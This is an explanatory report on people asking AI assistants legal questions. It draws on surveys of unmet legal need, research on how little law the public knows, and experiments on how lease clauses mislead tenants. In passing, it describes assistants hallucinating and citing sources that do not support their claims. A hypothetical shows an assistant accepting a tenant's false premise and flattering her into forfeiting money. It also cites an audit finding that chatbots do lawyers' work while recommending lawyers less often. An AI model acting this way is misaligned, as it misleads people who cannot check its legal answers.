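# AI Assistants as Sources of Legal Information for People Who Misunderstand the Law

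## Why do people take legal questions to AI assistants?

General-purpose AI assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are chatbots that answer questions on almost any subject. People ask them legal questions, including whether a landlord may keep a deposit, what to say to a bailiff, and how to fight a dismissal. Most of them have no lawyer to check the answer, and many already misunderstand the law, as surveys of public legal knowledge have found since at least the 2000s.

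Lawyers distinguish legal information, which states the law in general, from legal advice, which applies the law to a particular person's facts and includes a view on what that person should do. Legal information is a statement such as "A California landlord has 21 days after a tenant moves out to return the deposit or explain the deductions." Legal advice would be telling the tenant, "Your landlord is two weeks past the deadline, so write to her today and demand the money." In most American states only a licensed lawyer may give legal advice, so the distinction matters to anyone who builds a chatbot.

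An answer about California law may be no use to a tenant in Texas, because the rules depend on the jurisdiction, meaning the state, country or court system whose law applies. The question "How long does my landlord have to return my deposit?" can't be answered correctly without knowing where the home is. Texas gives landlords 30 days and New York gives them 14. England takes a different approach and requires most private landlords to put the deposit in a government-approved scheme within 30 days of receiving it. The rules also change over time. New York adopted its 14-day limit only in 2019, and older guides that give a different answer are still online.

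### How an assistant produces an answer

An AI assistant runs on a language model, a program that engineers train on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. The model writes its reply a fragment of a word at a time, choosing each fragment as a likely continuation of the text so far. Further training on ratings of its answers makes its replies more likely to be ones people find helpful. An assistant that relies on training alone cannot look up the statute. Its training text included the California rule, the Texas rule and a fifteen-year-old forum post about New York, and its reply follows whichever pattern best fits the wording of the question. An assistant with retrieval first searches the web or a fixed collection of documents, then writes its reply from the passages it finds, often with links. This makes a current, local answer much more likely if the search finds the right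 page.

A hallucination is a fluent AI statement that is false or that its cited source does not support. Retrieving sources reduces the risk but does not remove it, because an assistant can cite a real statute for a claim that the statute contradicts. How often assistants hallucinate varies widely with the system and the question.

Users do not seem to worry much about the errors specific to law. *AI in Legal Services* (Keating and Gosling, 2026) reports on workshops, an online community and a survey of 1,000 adults, carried out for the Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulators of lawyers in England and Wales. Participants mentioned made-up answers without prompting. They seldom thought of answers based on another country's law or on outdated law, though both alarmed them once the researchers described such scenarios. In the survey, 58% expected AI to make legal help more accurate.

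### What people do without a lawyer

Most people with a legal problem never consult a lawyer, and most do not think of the problem as legal. For the *Legal Problem and Resolution Survey 2023*, Ames, Gallop and colleagues (2024) interviewed 10,324 adults in England and Wales on behalf of the Ministry of Justice. They asked about everyday problems such as debts, faulty goods and disputes with employers, and avoided the word "legal" so that respondents would not leave out problems they did not consider legal. Half had experienced at least one such problem in the previous 18 months, and only 11% of those people initially saw it as legal.

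Half of the people with a problem went no further than self-help, such as searching the internet, reading a leaflet or talking to friends. Another 24% went as far as professional help, which includes advice charities and local councils as well as solicitors, and 12% used a formal process such as a court, an ombudsman or mediation. About 8% did nothing. Only 9% got help from a solicitor, a barrister, a law centre or the government's legal advice line. Cost was a common reason for not using a solicitor or barrister, given by 30% overall and 49% in the poorest households.

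Other surveys found that more people get help. Duncan reported in *Only half of public receive professional help for legal issues* that, in the Legal Needs Survey 2023 for the Law Society and the Legal Services Board, 52% of people with a legal issue had professional help and 38% had no help at all. That survey looked back over four years and counted wills, probate and house purchases, for which people routinely hire lawyers, and this probably explains much of the difference. The Legal Services Board (2026) now puts the share of adults with a legal problem who get no professional support at around 32%. By the breakdown in Ames and colleagues' survey, 58% got neither legal nor other professional advice. The 32% figure is safer for legal matters of every kind, but the 58% figure is closer to the rate for the disputes over refunds, rent and wages that people take to a chatbot.

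The standard source for the United States is the Legal Services Corporation (LSC), which distributes federal money to legal aid organisations. Its 2022 report estimated that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of the civil legal problems that substantially affected their lives, and LSC was still using that estimate in 2026. LSC also found that 74% of low-income households had at least one civil legal problem within a year, most often involving consumer purchases, health care, housing, or benefits and other income support.

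The 92% figure combines two groups of substantial problems. Respondents sought no legal help for 75% of them. They sought help for the other 25%, but in about two thirds of those cases, or roughly 16 or 17% of all substantial problems, they did not get all the help they needed. Most of the gap therefore consists of problems that nobody took to a lawyer, and some of those people surely managed well enough alone. The figure is not a count of people whom lawyers turned away.

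For 74% of their legal problems, respondents either thought that a lawyer could not help or were unsure. Among people who left at least one problem without legal help, 46% gave cost as a reason. Asking for help doesn't guarantee getting it, since limited funding forces LSC's grantees to turn away 49% of the eligible people who come to them.

An assistant removes two of these obstacles. Its basic version is usually free, and people can describe a problem, such as something a landlord did, without first classifying it as legal.

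People were looking up legal information on their own before chatbots existed. Advicenow's *Legal Needs, Legal Capability and the Role of Public Legal Education*, which draws on face-to-face interviews from 2010 and 2012, reports that about a quarter of people in Britain used the internet to deal with legal problems, while 6% used a lawyer and 4% used an advice agency. Advicenow's *LSRC Research* summarises earlier interviews with some 10,000 adults in England and Wales between 2006 and 2009. Among people who handled a problem alone, 65% of those who knew their rights fully achieved what they wanted, compared with 30% of those who did not. Among people who got advice, knowing their rights made little difference. People who know their rights may well differ in other ways, such as education, so knowledge need not account for the whole gap. But the pattern makes sense, because an adviser can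 make up for what a client doesn't know, while people acting alone have to rely on what they read.

### How many people say they ask AI

The best figure on use comes from a British survey of 3,287 people, conducted in December 2025 and January 2026 by the legal charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports that 1,428 of them had been through a legal dispute in the previous two years, and that 233 of those (16.3%) had asked a chatbot for help, information or advice about it. Among people with a recent dispute, 26% of 18-to-24-year-olds had done so, compared with 10% of those aged 55 to 64, although young people had no more disputes than anyone else. Users were also more likely to be male and in work.

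Only 6% of chatbot users relied on the chatbot alone. Chatbot users drew on an average of 3.7 sources of help, compared with 1.9 for other people. They were less likely to have consulted a solicitor (33.9% against 44.6%) but somewhat more likely to have used a legal advice helpline or Citizens Advice, a free advice charity. These figures weaken the idea that chatbot users have no other help, but only partly, because the other sources include relatives and search engines, which may repeat the same mistake.

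Two features of the survey limit what we can conclude from the 16.3%. JUSTICE recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer questionnaires, so everyone in the sample was at ease online. Its respondents had also dealt with lawyers far more than most people who have problems. In Ames and colleagues' survey, 5% of people with a problem had used a solicitor's firm. The JUSTICE respondents seem to have had in mind disputes they already recognised as legal, and the 16.3% does not measure how often people ask chatbots about the much larger number of problems they do not think of as legal.

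American figures are weaker. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and, according to the television programme Good Morning America, found that 49% had used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024. The programme's account mentions uses such as medical advice and diet, but not law. Companies with a commercial interest have published figures on legal use. *Survey* (Hollenbeck, 2026), a blog post for the transcription company Rev, reported that 65% of Americans have asked a chatbot for legal help. That cannot be right for the adult population if only 49% had used a chatbot for any purpose a month later. *The AI trust gap* (Stacker, 2026) describes a law firm's poll of 1,000 adults, which found that 42% would use AI before contacting a lawyer. This figure is plausible, but it measures what people expect to do.

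### What people ask

Real conversations show what people's legal questions look like, though they cannot show how common such questions are among the public. The most detailed study, *Legal Guidance in the Wild* (Mohseni and Spanakis, 2026), drew 2,122 English-language conversations from WildChat, a public archive of about a million exchanges with ChatGPT, and used an AI model to label each one. Two reviewers then checked 200 of the labels. The model had marked 88 of those conversations as requests for legal guidance, and the reviewers settled on 84.

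In 52% of the 1,367 conversations with legal content, users mainly wanted advice about their own rights and options, and in 21% they mainly wanted a legal concept or system explained. Another 13% asked how to carry out a procedure, such as filing an appeal, and 10% wanted a document drafted. The median conversation had two user messages, and the median message was 51 words long, which leaves little room for the facts of a case. A quarter of the requests for guidance involved more than one area of law.

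Immigration was the largest topic, at 14% of the requests for guidance. Criminal law, intellectual property, business and tax followed at about 11% each, with employment at 9% and housing at 8%. Mohseni and Spanakis deliberately overrepresented legal conversations in their sample, so it cannot show how often people raise the law at all. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), a study of the same archive, dates the transcripts to between April 2023 and May 2024. The users were an unusual group, early adopters using models that are now several generations old.

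Seventy-seven of the 233 chatbot users in JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI for advice* (2026) shared real conversations. These were mostly about everyday problems (faulty goods, refunds, deposits, evictions, neighbours and dismissal), with some on family law, debt and medical negligence. People chose which chats to share, so the embarrassing ones are probably missing. Several users wanted an explanation without legal jargon, and one pasted in an email from their own solicitor and asked for it in "normal person language". Others wanted a complaint letter or a second opinion on their lawyer's conduct. One asked to be talked through a court hearing because "I'm scared about the process", which free advice services rarely have time to do.

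Companies that run assistants can see far more conversations than any outside researcher, but they have published little about law. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026. In about 6% of them, users sought guidance on what to do in their own lives. Law was one of nine subject areas and fell outside the top four, the smallest of which made up 11% of these guidance conversations. Legal guidance therefore accounted for less than about one conversation in 150, excluding general questions about the law. On a service of this size, that is still a great many people. Some users told Claude that they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. Anthropic also summarises a separate analysis of Claude conversations by Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, which found that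 people were most likely to bring consequential work to the assistant when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on legal or financial questions.

*Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) found that popular chatbots increasingly perform tasks that courts reserve for lawyers, and recommend a lawyer less often than they used to.

Suppose a tenant wrongly believes her landlord may keep her deposit to cover ordinary wear to the carpet, and she asks an assistant to help her write a polite letter requesting half of it back. The assistant may point out that the law where she lives does not allow the deduction. She then learns this for free, at eleven at night, about a problem she would never have taken to a lawyer. Or the assistant may accept her premise and write an excellent letter, and she gives up half her money, surer than before that the landlord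 was entitled to it. A participant in one of Keating and Gosling's workshops expected the second outcome, since the AI "really doesn't want to disappoint you". With so many people asking, it matters a great deal which outcome is more common, and for which questions.

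## How much law do people know?

Many people misunderstand the law, like the tenant who thinks her landlord may charge her for ordinary wear. *Ignorance in Bliss* (Pleasence and Balmer, 2012) traces tests of the public's legal knowledge back to the 1960s. In the larger recent tests, people got between a third and a half of the questions wrong, and on some topics they did worse than chance. Their mistakes also tend to go in the same direction, which makes them hard to correct, because people who are sure of a rule will not ask whether it exists.

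### Shopping, renting, work and living together

The broadest British evidence comes from the Civil and Social Justice Panel Survey, for which interviewers questioned 5,113 people, by Advicenow's count, at home in England and Wales in 2010 and 2012. *Wrong about Rights* (Pleasence, Balmer and Denvir, 2017) analyses their answers to factual questions about people's rights in imaginary situations involving rented housing, a job or a purchase. Denvir reports in an article for Ulster University that they answered 71% of the housing questions correctly, 66% of the employment questions and 34% of the consumer questions. They answered 59% correctly overall, slightly better than guessing.

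People scored far worse on consumer law than they would have by guessing. Only 20% gave three or more correct answers out of five, according to The Legal Education Foundation, which funded research on the survey. A score that low means people held definite but wrong beliefs about the law. Denvir attributes this to people describing what shops do. Retailers routinely let customers cancel an order that arrives late, refund things bought by mistake and swap a faulty product for a new one, even when the law does not oblige them to. Parliament has since rewritten much of this law in the Consumer Rights Act 2015, so the 34% score does not measure knowledge of today's rules.

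American research has concentrated on dismissal. In every state except Montana, an employer may dismiss a worker without a fixed-term contract for any reason, even a bad one, or none, a rule called employment at will. The law forbids some reasons, such as race, and a contract can give the worker more protection. Pauline Kim, a law professor, tested whether workers knew this. In 1996 she gave a questionnaire to 337 people claiming unemployment benefit in St Louis, Missouri, and she later extended the research to California and New York. She described a series of dismissals, told people to assume that there was no contract and no discrimination, and asked whether a court would find each one lawful, regardless of the result they would prefer.

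*How Wrong Are Employees About Their Rights, and Why Does It Matter?* (Estlund, 2002) compares the three states. In each, about 90% of respondents thought it unlawful to fire someone out of personal dislike, and between 81% and 86% thought it unlawful to fire someone in order to hire a cheaper replacement. Both kinds of firing are lawful. Most people still believed the second was unlawful after reading a company manual that reserved the right to dismiss without cause. Estlund also cites a nationwide survey by Freeman and Rogers (1999), in which 83% thought it unlawful to fire an employee for no reason.

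Six of the dismissals in Kim's St Louis survey had no good business reason. Four of these were lawful in Missouri. The other two were unlawful because the employer was punishing someone for reporting fire-code violations or for refusing to take part in illegal billing. Anyone who called all six unlawful would score exactly two, as 63% of respondents did. Most of them seem to have applied a rule that an employer needs a good reason to dismiss someone, which Missouri law does not require.

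For *Law, Belief and Aspiration*, Rowell asked 869 people in six American states about ten of their own state's laws, and what they thought each law should be. Brian Tamanaha's 2017 review in Jotwell, an online journal in which law professors recommend new research, reports that people were wrong a third of the time. They did best on whether their state had an income tax (83% correct) and worst on whether they had to report a felony to the police (47%). Almost two thirds of the Texans and Montanans wrongly believed that their state banned texting while driving. Texas has since brought in a ban, in September 2017.

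Only 38% of Rowell's respondents were wrong about employment at will, less than half the error rate that Kim found for the dismissals above. The surveys were done in different years and mostly in different states, but the wording probably matters more. Rowell asked about the general rule, while Kim described a boss firing someone he dislikes. Some people may know the general rule but not believe that it allows anything so unfair. People who need help with a dismissal have a particular boss in mind, so Kim's figures are probably the better guide to what they believe.

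In England and Wales, an unmarried couple who live together never acquire the general legal rights of spouses, however long they stay together. Many people think they do, through what is usually called common law marriage. Pleasence and Balmer report that in a British survey of 2000, 38% thought a couple separating after ten years together would have the same rights to financial support as a divorcing couple, and 37% thought a bereaved partner would have a spouse's right to stay in a home bought in the other's name. The share of people who believe in common law marriage has hardly changed since. COVER's *People 'mistakenly believe' cohabiting couples have marriage rights* puts it at 47% in 2005, and a University of Exeter press release of 2019 is titled *46% of us are under the wrong impression that cohabiting couples form a common law marriage*. The British government has proposed some automatic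 rights for cohabiting couples, which the campaign group Your Relationship Your Choice opposes in *Baroness Deech tells Justice Secretary*.

The newest survey, *Unequal and Unjust* (2026), reports the answers of 1,613 Americans questioned online in January 2026 for Equal Justice Works, a charity that campaigns for wider access to legal help. Asked when a court would give them a lawyer, 41% thought it would in a discrimination case, 40% in a child custody case, 30% in a divorce and 26% in an eviction. American courts generally appoint lawyers only in criminal cases. Some of these answers are partly right, because New York City and a few states fund lawyers for poorer tenants facing eviction, and many states appoint one for a parent when the state itself tries to remove a child. But nobody appoints a lawyer for an ordinary divorce, and a person who expects one may make no other plans.

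People whose work depends on a body of law may not know it either. *Do People Know the Law?* (Van Rooij, 2021) reviews research on lay people and professionals in fields including employment, family matters, criminal justice, education and health care. It finds that ignorance and misunderstanding are common in all of them, though the level varies with the law, the people and the place. Global Relay's *What behavioral science teaches us about compliance* gives the examples of school administrators who do not know education law and doctors who do not know important parts of health law and the rules on medical liability. This matters because the public often learns the rules from people such as head teachers and practice managers.

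### The law people think there ought to be

Kim attributed her results to what she called a fairness heuristic, a mental shortcut by which workers assume that whatever is unfair must also be illegal. Other researchers have found much the same in family law and criminal law, and van Rooij's review concludes that people tend to equate their own norms with legal rules.

If people learned the law from the place they live in, their beliefs should differ where the law differs. Pleasence and Balmer point out that Kim's workers held nearly the same beliefs in Missouri, California and New York, although the three states' laws varied widely. Darley, Carlsmith and Robinson (2001), in *The Ex Ante Function of the Criminal Law*, made the same comparison for criminal law in Wisconsin, Texas, South Dakota and North Dakota. On three of the four topics in this small study, beliefs varied little from state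 to state.

The exception was deadly force in defence of property, which Texas law permits more freely than most states do. Texans were fairly accurate about this, but the difference between them and everyone else disappeared when the researchers controlled for people's own attitudes to such force. Texans apparently got the answer right because their law matches their opinions.

Rowell asked each person both what the law was and what it should be. The two answers tended to match, though they differed about a third of the time. On four of her ten topics, people's preferences predicted their beliefs about the law better than the law itself did. Tamanaha notes that people may imagine that the law is what they want, or they may come to approve of whatever they think the law is.

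The cohabitation figures suggest that people's moral views only partly explain their beliefs about the law. Pleasence and Balmer reanalysed a 2006 British survey that asked whether couples who had lived together for ten years should have the rights of spouses. Of the people who thought they should, 55% believed in common law marriage, compared with 44% of those who thought they should not. The eleven-point gap is modest, and the second group had no moral reason to imagine such a right.

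People may believe in common-law marriage because they have heard of it. The historian Rebecca Probert, whose work Pleasence and Balmer cite, found that the myth goes back only to the 1970s, when newspapers began to use the phrase regularly and without disapproval. As late as January 2012, the price-comparison site Confused.com still listed "common law" as a marital status. Someone who has ticked that box on an insurance form could reasonably think the status exists.

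People also mistake custom for law in shops and workplaces. A customer who has always been given refunds concludes that they are a legal right. Estlund suggests that American employers give their staff a similar impression. Many hold hearings and appeals for dismissed workers even though their handbooks insist that they may fire anyone, and this practice influences what workers believe more than the handbooks do.

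Not knowing the law does not trouble most people most of the time. A person who has never read the law on theft can still avoid stealing, because the law and ordinary morality agree. Tamanaha suggests that much obedience to law may come from this match between rules and intuitions. Van Rooij, quoted in Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review* (2021), warns that the connection between knowledge and compliance may not be "as linear and simple as it may seem". But moral instinct does not help with deadlines and formalities, or where lawmakers have chosen a rule that most people find unfair.

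### Rights people do not know they have

Most of the examples so far are of people who think the law protects them more than it does. The opposite mistake is harder to spot in surveys, since people who believe they have no rights may not think of the matter as legal. The Legal Education Foundation reports that most people in the English and Welsh panel put their legal problems down to bad luck. In the Equal Justice Works survey, only half of respondents ticked a dispute with a landlord as a legal issue, 48% ticked foreclosure, and 70% ticked job discrimination.

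*When legal rights are not a reality* (Denvir, Balmer and Pleasence, 2013) gives examples from the 2010 interviews. One person believed that anyone who ticks the terms and conditions on a website has no rights, although regulations at the time gave online buyers many. Several employees thought they had to accept any change their employer made to their terms or find another job. Other people overestimated their rights. One tenant believed it was lawful to stop paying rent until the landlord made repairs, a mistake that could have led to eviction.

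Employers also make mistakes about the law, and they tend to overestimate their legal risk. Estlund cites a 1992 RAND study that put the direct cost of American wrongful-dismissal lawsuits at about $10 per employee and found that employers set the size of their workforces as if the cost were a hundred times higher. Later work cast doubt on the size of that effect, but Estlund argued that even if the study was off by a factor of ten, employers were considerably overestimating the danger.

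Tests of legal knowledge may exaggerate how much people overestimate their rights. Researchers have been drawn to employment at will and cohabitation because the law there is less generous than the public expects. A survey about little-known entitlements, such as unclaimed benefits or the right to cancel an online order, might well find that people underestimate their rights.

### What a correct answer proves

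Researchers have measured legal knowledge in three main ways, and each can mislead.

The simplest way to measure legal knowledge is to ask people how well they know their rights. Denvir and colleagues did this for 1,760 real problems in the 2010 round of the panel survey. For 41% of the problems, people said that they had understood their legal position completely or mostly from the start. The figure was highest for consumer problems, at 58%. Yet the public scored 34% on the factual questions about consumer law, and Denvir reports that people with a consumer problem who claimed to know their rights did no better on those questions than people who made no such claim. When interviewers asked about the same problem again in the second round, a quarter of respondents rated their understanding lower than before, some perhaps because they had found out how little they knew.

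Fixed questions about an imaginary situation are better because researchers can mark the answers, but people sometimes guess. Suppose every question has two possible answers and people who do not know choose at random. The panel's score of 66% for employment law would then mean that only 32% knew the answer, since half of the remaining 68% would have guessed correctly. Random guessing cannot explain a score well below 50%, so the consumer result points to false beliefs.

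In discussing Kim's surveys, Denvir and colleagues point out that people can also answer a legal question correctly because the law happens to match their moral views. In St Louis, 89% of respondents correctly said that an employer may not fire someone for reporting fire-code violations, but roughly the same proportion wrongly said that an employer may not fire someone out of dislike. So the correct answers probably don't show knowledge of the law.

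British surveys had asked whether cohabiting couples have the same rights as married ones, but people can't properly answer that question without knowing the law of marriage. Pleasence and Balmer therefore had interviewers describe a couple and ask about their rights, randomly varying whether the couple were married and how long they had been together, from a month to twenty years. People held strikingly similar beliefs about married and cohabiting couples, and were often wrong about marriage as well as cohabitation.

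The third approach is to ask people to explain their legal position. Denvir and colleagues examined these explanations for 1,056 problems where people claimed to understand their position completely or mostly, either from the outset or later on. In 42% of cases, the answer set out some right or legal position. In 26%, the person described what had happened or how it had ended. One man, for example, said his girlfriend had spent the money he gave her to look after. In another 11%, the person could not say, and in 8% they offered something general, such as a right to be heard. The rest said who was to blame, said they had no rights, or gave answers that looked mistaken.

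The 42% does not measure how many people knew the law, because the researchers sorted answers by type without marking them right or wrong. A reply as short as "could get a refund" may rest on common sense. The other 58% were not all ignorant of the law, since a person asked about their "legal position" may reasonably describe what happened instead. One man cited a "faulty goods act" that does not exist but was right that he was entitled to a replacement. Denvir and colleagues concluded that no single question format can settle how much law people know, and that researchers also need to ask people how they know it. Still, the open question comes closest to real life, because a person who consults a solicitor or types into a chatbot has to put the problem into words. Many will describe what happened and leave out the legal point.

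### Who knows least

Some evidence suggests that people with less education know less about the law. Tamanaha reports that Rowell's older and better-educated respondents were better informed. The University of Exeter found that 50% of people without qualifications believed in common law marriage, compared with 39% of those with degrees. In Kim's St Louis survey, people whose education ended with a high school diploma got 38% of the six telling questions right, and those with some graduate education got 50%. However, the second group had only 18 people, and guessing would also get an average of 50% on questions with two possible answers.

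Other results, however, suggest that education raises confidence more reliably than knowledge. In the English and Welsh panel, people without qualifications did significantly better than others on rented housing, and education made little difference to the employment and consumer scores. Denvir and colleagues found no relationship between education and the kind of answer people gave in their own words. In a Dutch survey on recognising situations in which constitutional values apply, described by Leiden University (2023), better-educated people were more confident but scored no higher, and lawyers did no better than anyone else. Lawyers in the English and Welsh panel did score higher on housing and consumer law.

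Legal knowledge does not vary consistently with age. The oldest people in the panel scored relatively low on all three subjects, while older Americans did better in Rowell's survey. The youngest adults did badly on renting but were by far the least likely to believe that common law marriage exists: 28% did, compared with 52% of people aged 25 to 64.

People do not reliably know more than others about the rules that affect them. Employed people knew more employment law than others in the panel, but tenants knew no more than others about renting. In the British survey of 2006, 53% of cohabiting people believed in common law marriage, the same share as among married people. In the later survey, COVER found the belief more common in households with children (55%) than in those without (41%), even though parents can lose a great deal in a separation. Rowell found no relationship between how important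 people thought a topic was and how accurately they answered. Pleasence and Balmer are more hopeful, citing a survey of British employees in which 40% of those with dependent children knew "a lot or a fair amount" about the parental right to request flexible working, against 27% of others. But that wording suggests that people rated their own knowledge, and self-ratings are poor evidence.

### What the mistakes cost

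Estlund argues that workers who wrongly think the law protects them against unfair dismissal have no reason to bargain for that protection, join a union to get it, or ask for higher pay to make up for its absence. Employers then benefit from the loyalty of workers who feel secure, without having to provide job security.

Couples can lose more. In England and Wales, a cohabiting partner cannot claim maintenance after a separation and inherits nothing automatically if the other dies without a will. Pleasence and Balmer cite research on separated couples which found that many would have been better off married, especially mothers with no share in the home. The law causes that hardship, but the myth of common-law marriage makes it worse because couples who believe it see less reason to marry, write a will or put both names on the deeds.

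People who underestimate their rights don't make claims they could have made. They may also leave legal problems unresolved, which Advicenow links to money trouble, poor physical and mental health, and stress.

It is less certain how much knowing more law would help people. In the earlier English and Welsh interviews, people who handled a problem alone got what they wanted far more often if they said they knew their rights. But they were judging their own knowledge, and Denvir and colleagues say there is little reliable evidence that knowing one's rights leads to better outcomes. Some of the employees who told interviewers they had "no rights" knew about the right in question but thought they would lose their job if they used it.

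## How easily can people's beliefs about the law be changed?

People may abandon even firm beliefs about the law within minutes of reading something that looks authoritative, whether or not it is correct. The clearest evidence comes from legal scholar Meirav Furth-Matzkin's *The Harmful Effects of Unenforceable Contract Terms* (2019), which tested how tenants react to a single clause in a lease. Furth-Matzkin gave Massachusetts residents different versions of the same lease and then described a problem in the apartment. Some versions contained an unenforceable term, a clause that a court would refuse to apply because it conflicts with the law.

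### A leaking roof and a ruined television

Each participant imagined renting a two-bedroom apartment in Boston for $2,000 a month, and read and signed a one-year lease. In the story, the roof starts to leak. The tenant phones the landlord and then sends a letter of complaint, but the landlord does nothing. Two months later, rain comes through the roof and damages the tenant's television, which would cost $200 to repair or $400 to replace.

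Massachusetts law makes the landlord pay. Landlords must maintain the roof so that it keeps out wind, rain and snow, and once they learn of an unsafe condition they must take reasonable care to correct it. Under the state's General Laws (chapter 186, sections 15 and 19), a lease cannot remove this duty, and a clause that excuses landlords from the results of their own negligence (failure to take reasonable care) has no legal effect. Furth-Matzkin based the story on *Bishop v. TES Realty Trust*, a 2011 case in which plaster from a leaking ceiling fell into a tenant's eye. The state's highest court held that the landlord had a duty to fix the roof after receiving notice and could not disclaim liability for failing to do so.

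For the first experiment, Furth-Matzkin recruited 397 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. She randomly gave each person one of three leases that differed in only one clause. The first lawfully excused the landlord from paying for damage unless the landlord's own negligence or recklessness had caused it. The second unlawfully excused the landlord even in those cases. The third did not mention liability and had a clause about keys and locks instead. Participants then wrote what they would do about the television.

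Of the people who read the lawful clause, 2% would have paid for the damage themselves without contacting the landlord, compared with 16% of those whose lease did not mention liability and 23% of those who read the unenforceable clause. The share who would simply have taken the matter up with the landlord was 71% with the lawful clause, 48% with no clause and 42% with the unenforceable one.

Furth-Matzkin concludes that the unenforceable clause made tenants worse off even compared with a lease that did not mention liability. This experiment is only weak evidence for that. Among tenants with the unenforceable clause, 23% gave up a valid claim, compared with 16% of those whose lease did not mention liability, but each group had about 130 people, so a gap of this size could easily arise by chance. The third experiment found a similar gap of nine points, so the effect is probably real but modest.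 The lawful clause made a much bigger difference, reducing the share who gave up a valid claim from 16% to almost zero.

Very few people in any group thought of checking the law. Between 2% and 8% would have searched the web or asked friends or family, although 18% to 25% would have sought legal advice or taken legal action.

### Paying people to find the right answer

In the second experiment, Furth-Matzkin told 105 people to assume that the landlord had been negligent and asked whether the landlord had to pay for the repair. She offered a $2 bonus for a correct answer and let people use any source, including the web. The landlord does have to pay, and 89% of those who read the lawful clause said so, as did 72% of those whose lease did not mention liability, but only 32% of those who read the unenforceable clause.

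Part of the reason is that people who read the unenforceable clause were less likely to search the web. Only 57% of them did, compared with 66% of people who read the lawful clause and 91% of people whose lease did not mention liability. Apparently, reading a clause about liability, lawful or not, led some people to think they already had the answer.

Searching helped people who had read the unenforceable clause, but they still did worse than the other people who searched. Only 6% of those who read the unenforceable clause and did not search gave the right answer, compared with 52% of those who searched. The question had two possible answers, so 52% is about what people would score by guessing. Among people who searched, 87% were right after reading the lawful clause and 73% after reading a lease with no clause on liability.

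These last figures come from very few people. Each group had about 35 members, so only about 20 people read the unenforceable clause and then searched, and the 6% is probably one person out of about 15. People also chose whether to search, and those who did may have already doubted the clause. Furth-Matzkin did not record which pages they found, and 83% of searchers spent ten minutes or less. The drop from 72% to 32% across whole groups is much more reliable than the comparisons among searchers.

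Furth-Matzkin suggests that the searches failed because legal information online is hard to find and understand, and because people strongly presume that whatever is in a contract binds them. How tenants word their searches may matter too, because a tenant who assumes the clause is valid may look for ways around it without checking whether it is.

### One correct statement of the law

The third experiment removed the difficulty of searching. Furth-Matzkin recruited 405 Massachusetts tenants, gave them the same three leases and the same story, and told half of them to imagine that they had read the law online. This half read that landlords in their state must maintain and repair the roof, and that a lease cannot free a landlord from liability for negligence. She then asked the tenants what they would do, and how likely they thought they were to win in court if the landlord refused to pay.

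| Lease | Would pay themselves, not told the law | Would pay themselves, told the law | Expected to win, not told the law | Expected to win, told the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful clause | 3% | 2% | 75% | 88% |
| No clause on liability | 13% | 3% | 52% | 82% |
| Unenforceable clause | 22% | 5% | 25% | 74% |

Once people knew the law, the version of the lease they had read made no statistically significant difference to either answer. Two sentences of correct information had an especially large effect on confidence, raising the share who expected to win from a quarter to three quarters among people who had read the unenforceable clause. People whose lease did not mention liability, and who therefore had not been misled by a false clause, also gained a good deal.

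However, this is close to the best possible case for legal information. Furth-Matzkin told participants to assume that they had read the information, and it answered exactly the question they faced. They did not have to find the right page, decide whether to trust it, or work out that it applied to them. She warns that people absorb information less well in real life than in a survey, and that compulsory disclosures have a poor record because people ignore them or don't understand them.

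None of the three experiments involved an AI assistant, but they bear on any new source of legal information. An assistant's reply is more like the statement in the third experiment than a page of search results, because it is short and fits the situation the person described. If the reply is correct, it may succeed where the web searches in the second experiment mostly failed. If it is wrong, many people will probably accept it, as they accepted a clause that the law forbids. We don't know how strong this effect would be, because a lease has special authority for the person who signed it, and people may give a chatbot more or less weight. A tenant may also paste the unenforceable clause into the chat, and the result then depends on whether the assistant challenges it.

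There are other reasons not to apply the percentages directly to real tenants. The participants were paid online workers, who tend to be younger and more educated than the general population, and they reported what they would do about an imaginary television. A real tenant with $400 at stake might search for longer than ten minutes, but might also be slower to demand the money for fear of angering a landlord who could refuse to renew the lease. The experiments cannot show which of these opposing effects is stronger.

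### How often leases misstate the law

These experiments matter because unenforceable clauses appear to be common in real leases. For *On the Unexpected Use of Unenforceable Contract Terms* (2017), Furth-Matzkin had earlier checked 70 leases from the Boston area against Massachusetts law. She found at least one unenforceable clause in 51 of them (73%) and at least one misleading clause in 93%. Sixteen leases (23%) contained an unlawful disclaimer of liability like the one in the experiments. Every lease left out at least 19 of the 26 provisions she looked for on tenants' rights and landlords' duties.

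The sample was small, and the tenants who supplied leases were mostly students. But the Boston leases are probably typical. The law and politics scholars David Hoffman and Anton Strezhnev studied 170,000 Philadelphia leases from 2005 to 2019. According to Axios' *Landlords are inserting more illegal terms in leases, study finds*, they concluded that the leases were "highly likely to contain unenforceable terms" and had become more favourable to landlords over time. Three kinds of unlawful clause became more common. One makes the tenant accept the property "as is", although the law requires it to be habitable. Another, the clause used in the leaking-roof experiments, bars the tenant from suing over the landlord's negligence. The third allows the landlord to seize property and charge extra if the tenant stays after the lease ends.

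Hoffman and Strezhnev attribute much of the increase to shared forms. Landlords used to rely on local documents, but now many download a form for a small fee and use it regardless of local law. Some landlords therefore probably misstate the law without knowing it. The law professor Florencia Marotta-Wurgler's Jotwell review of the Boston study also suggests this, since individual landlords in the study used unenforceable clauses more often than commercial landlords did. Others act deliberately. Furth-Matzkin cites an interview with a Philadelphia housing lawyer who left tenants' rights out of the leases he drafted because including them would "draw the tenant's attention" to them.

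A landlord risks little by including an illegal clause in a lease. If a tenant challenges it, the court will usually strike it out and leave the rest of the lease in force. Many tenants never challenge the clause in court. Hoffman told Axios that landlords use these clauses to pressure people into leaving, and that tenants often miss their eviction hearings and lose by default, even when the clause they broke was illegal.

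Many tenants turn to their lease when something goes wrong. Furth-Matzkin also surveyed 279 Massachusetts tenants, and 51% of those who had had a problem said it led them to look at their lease. Jotwell's review reports that more than 90% of renters had looked to their lease to find out their rights and responsibilities. This figure is probably higher because it includes people who did so at other times. According to the review, almost half consulted nothing else, and only 3% threatened legal action. So most people may sign a lease without thinking much about its terms, but they read it when they need to know their rights, and a false clause can then do a lot of harm.

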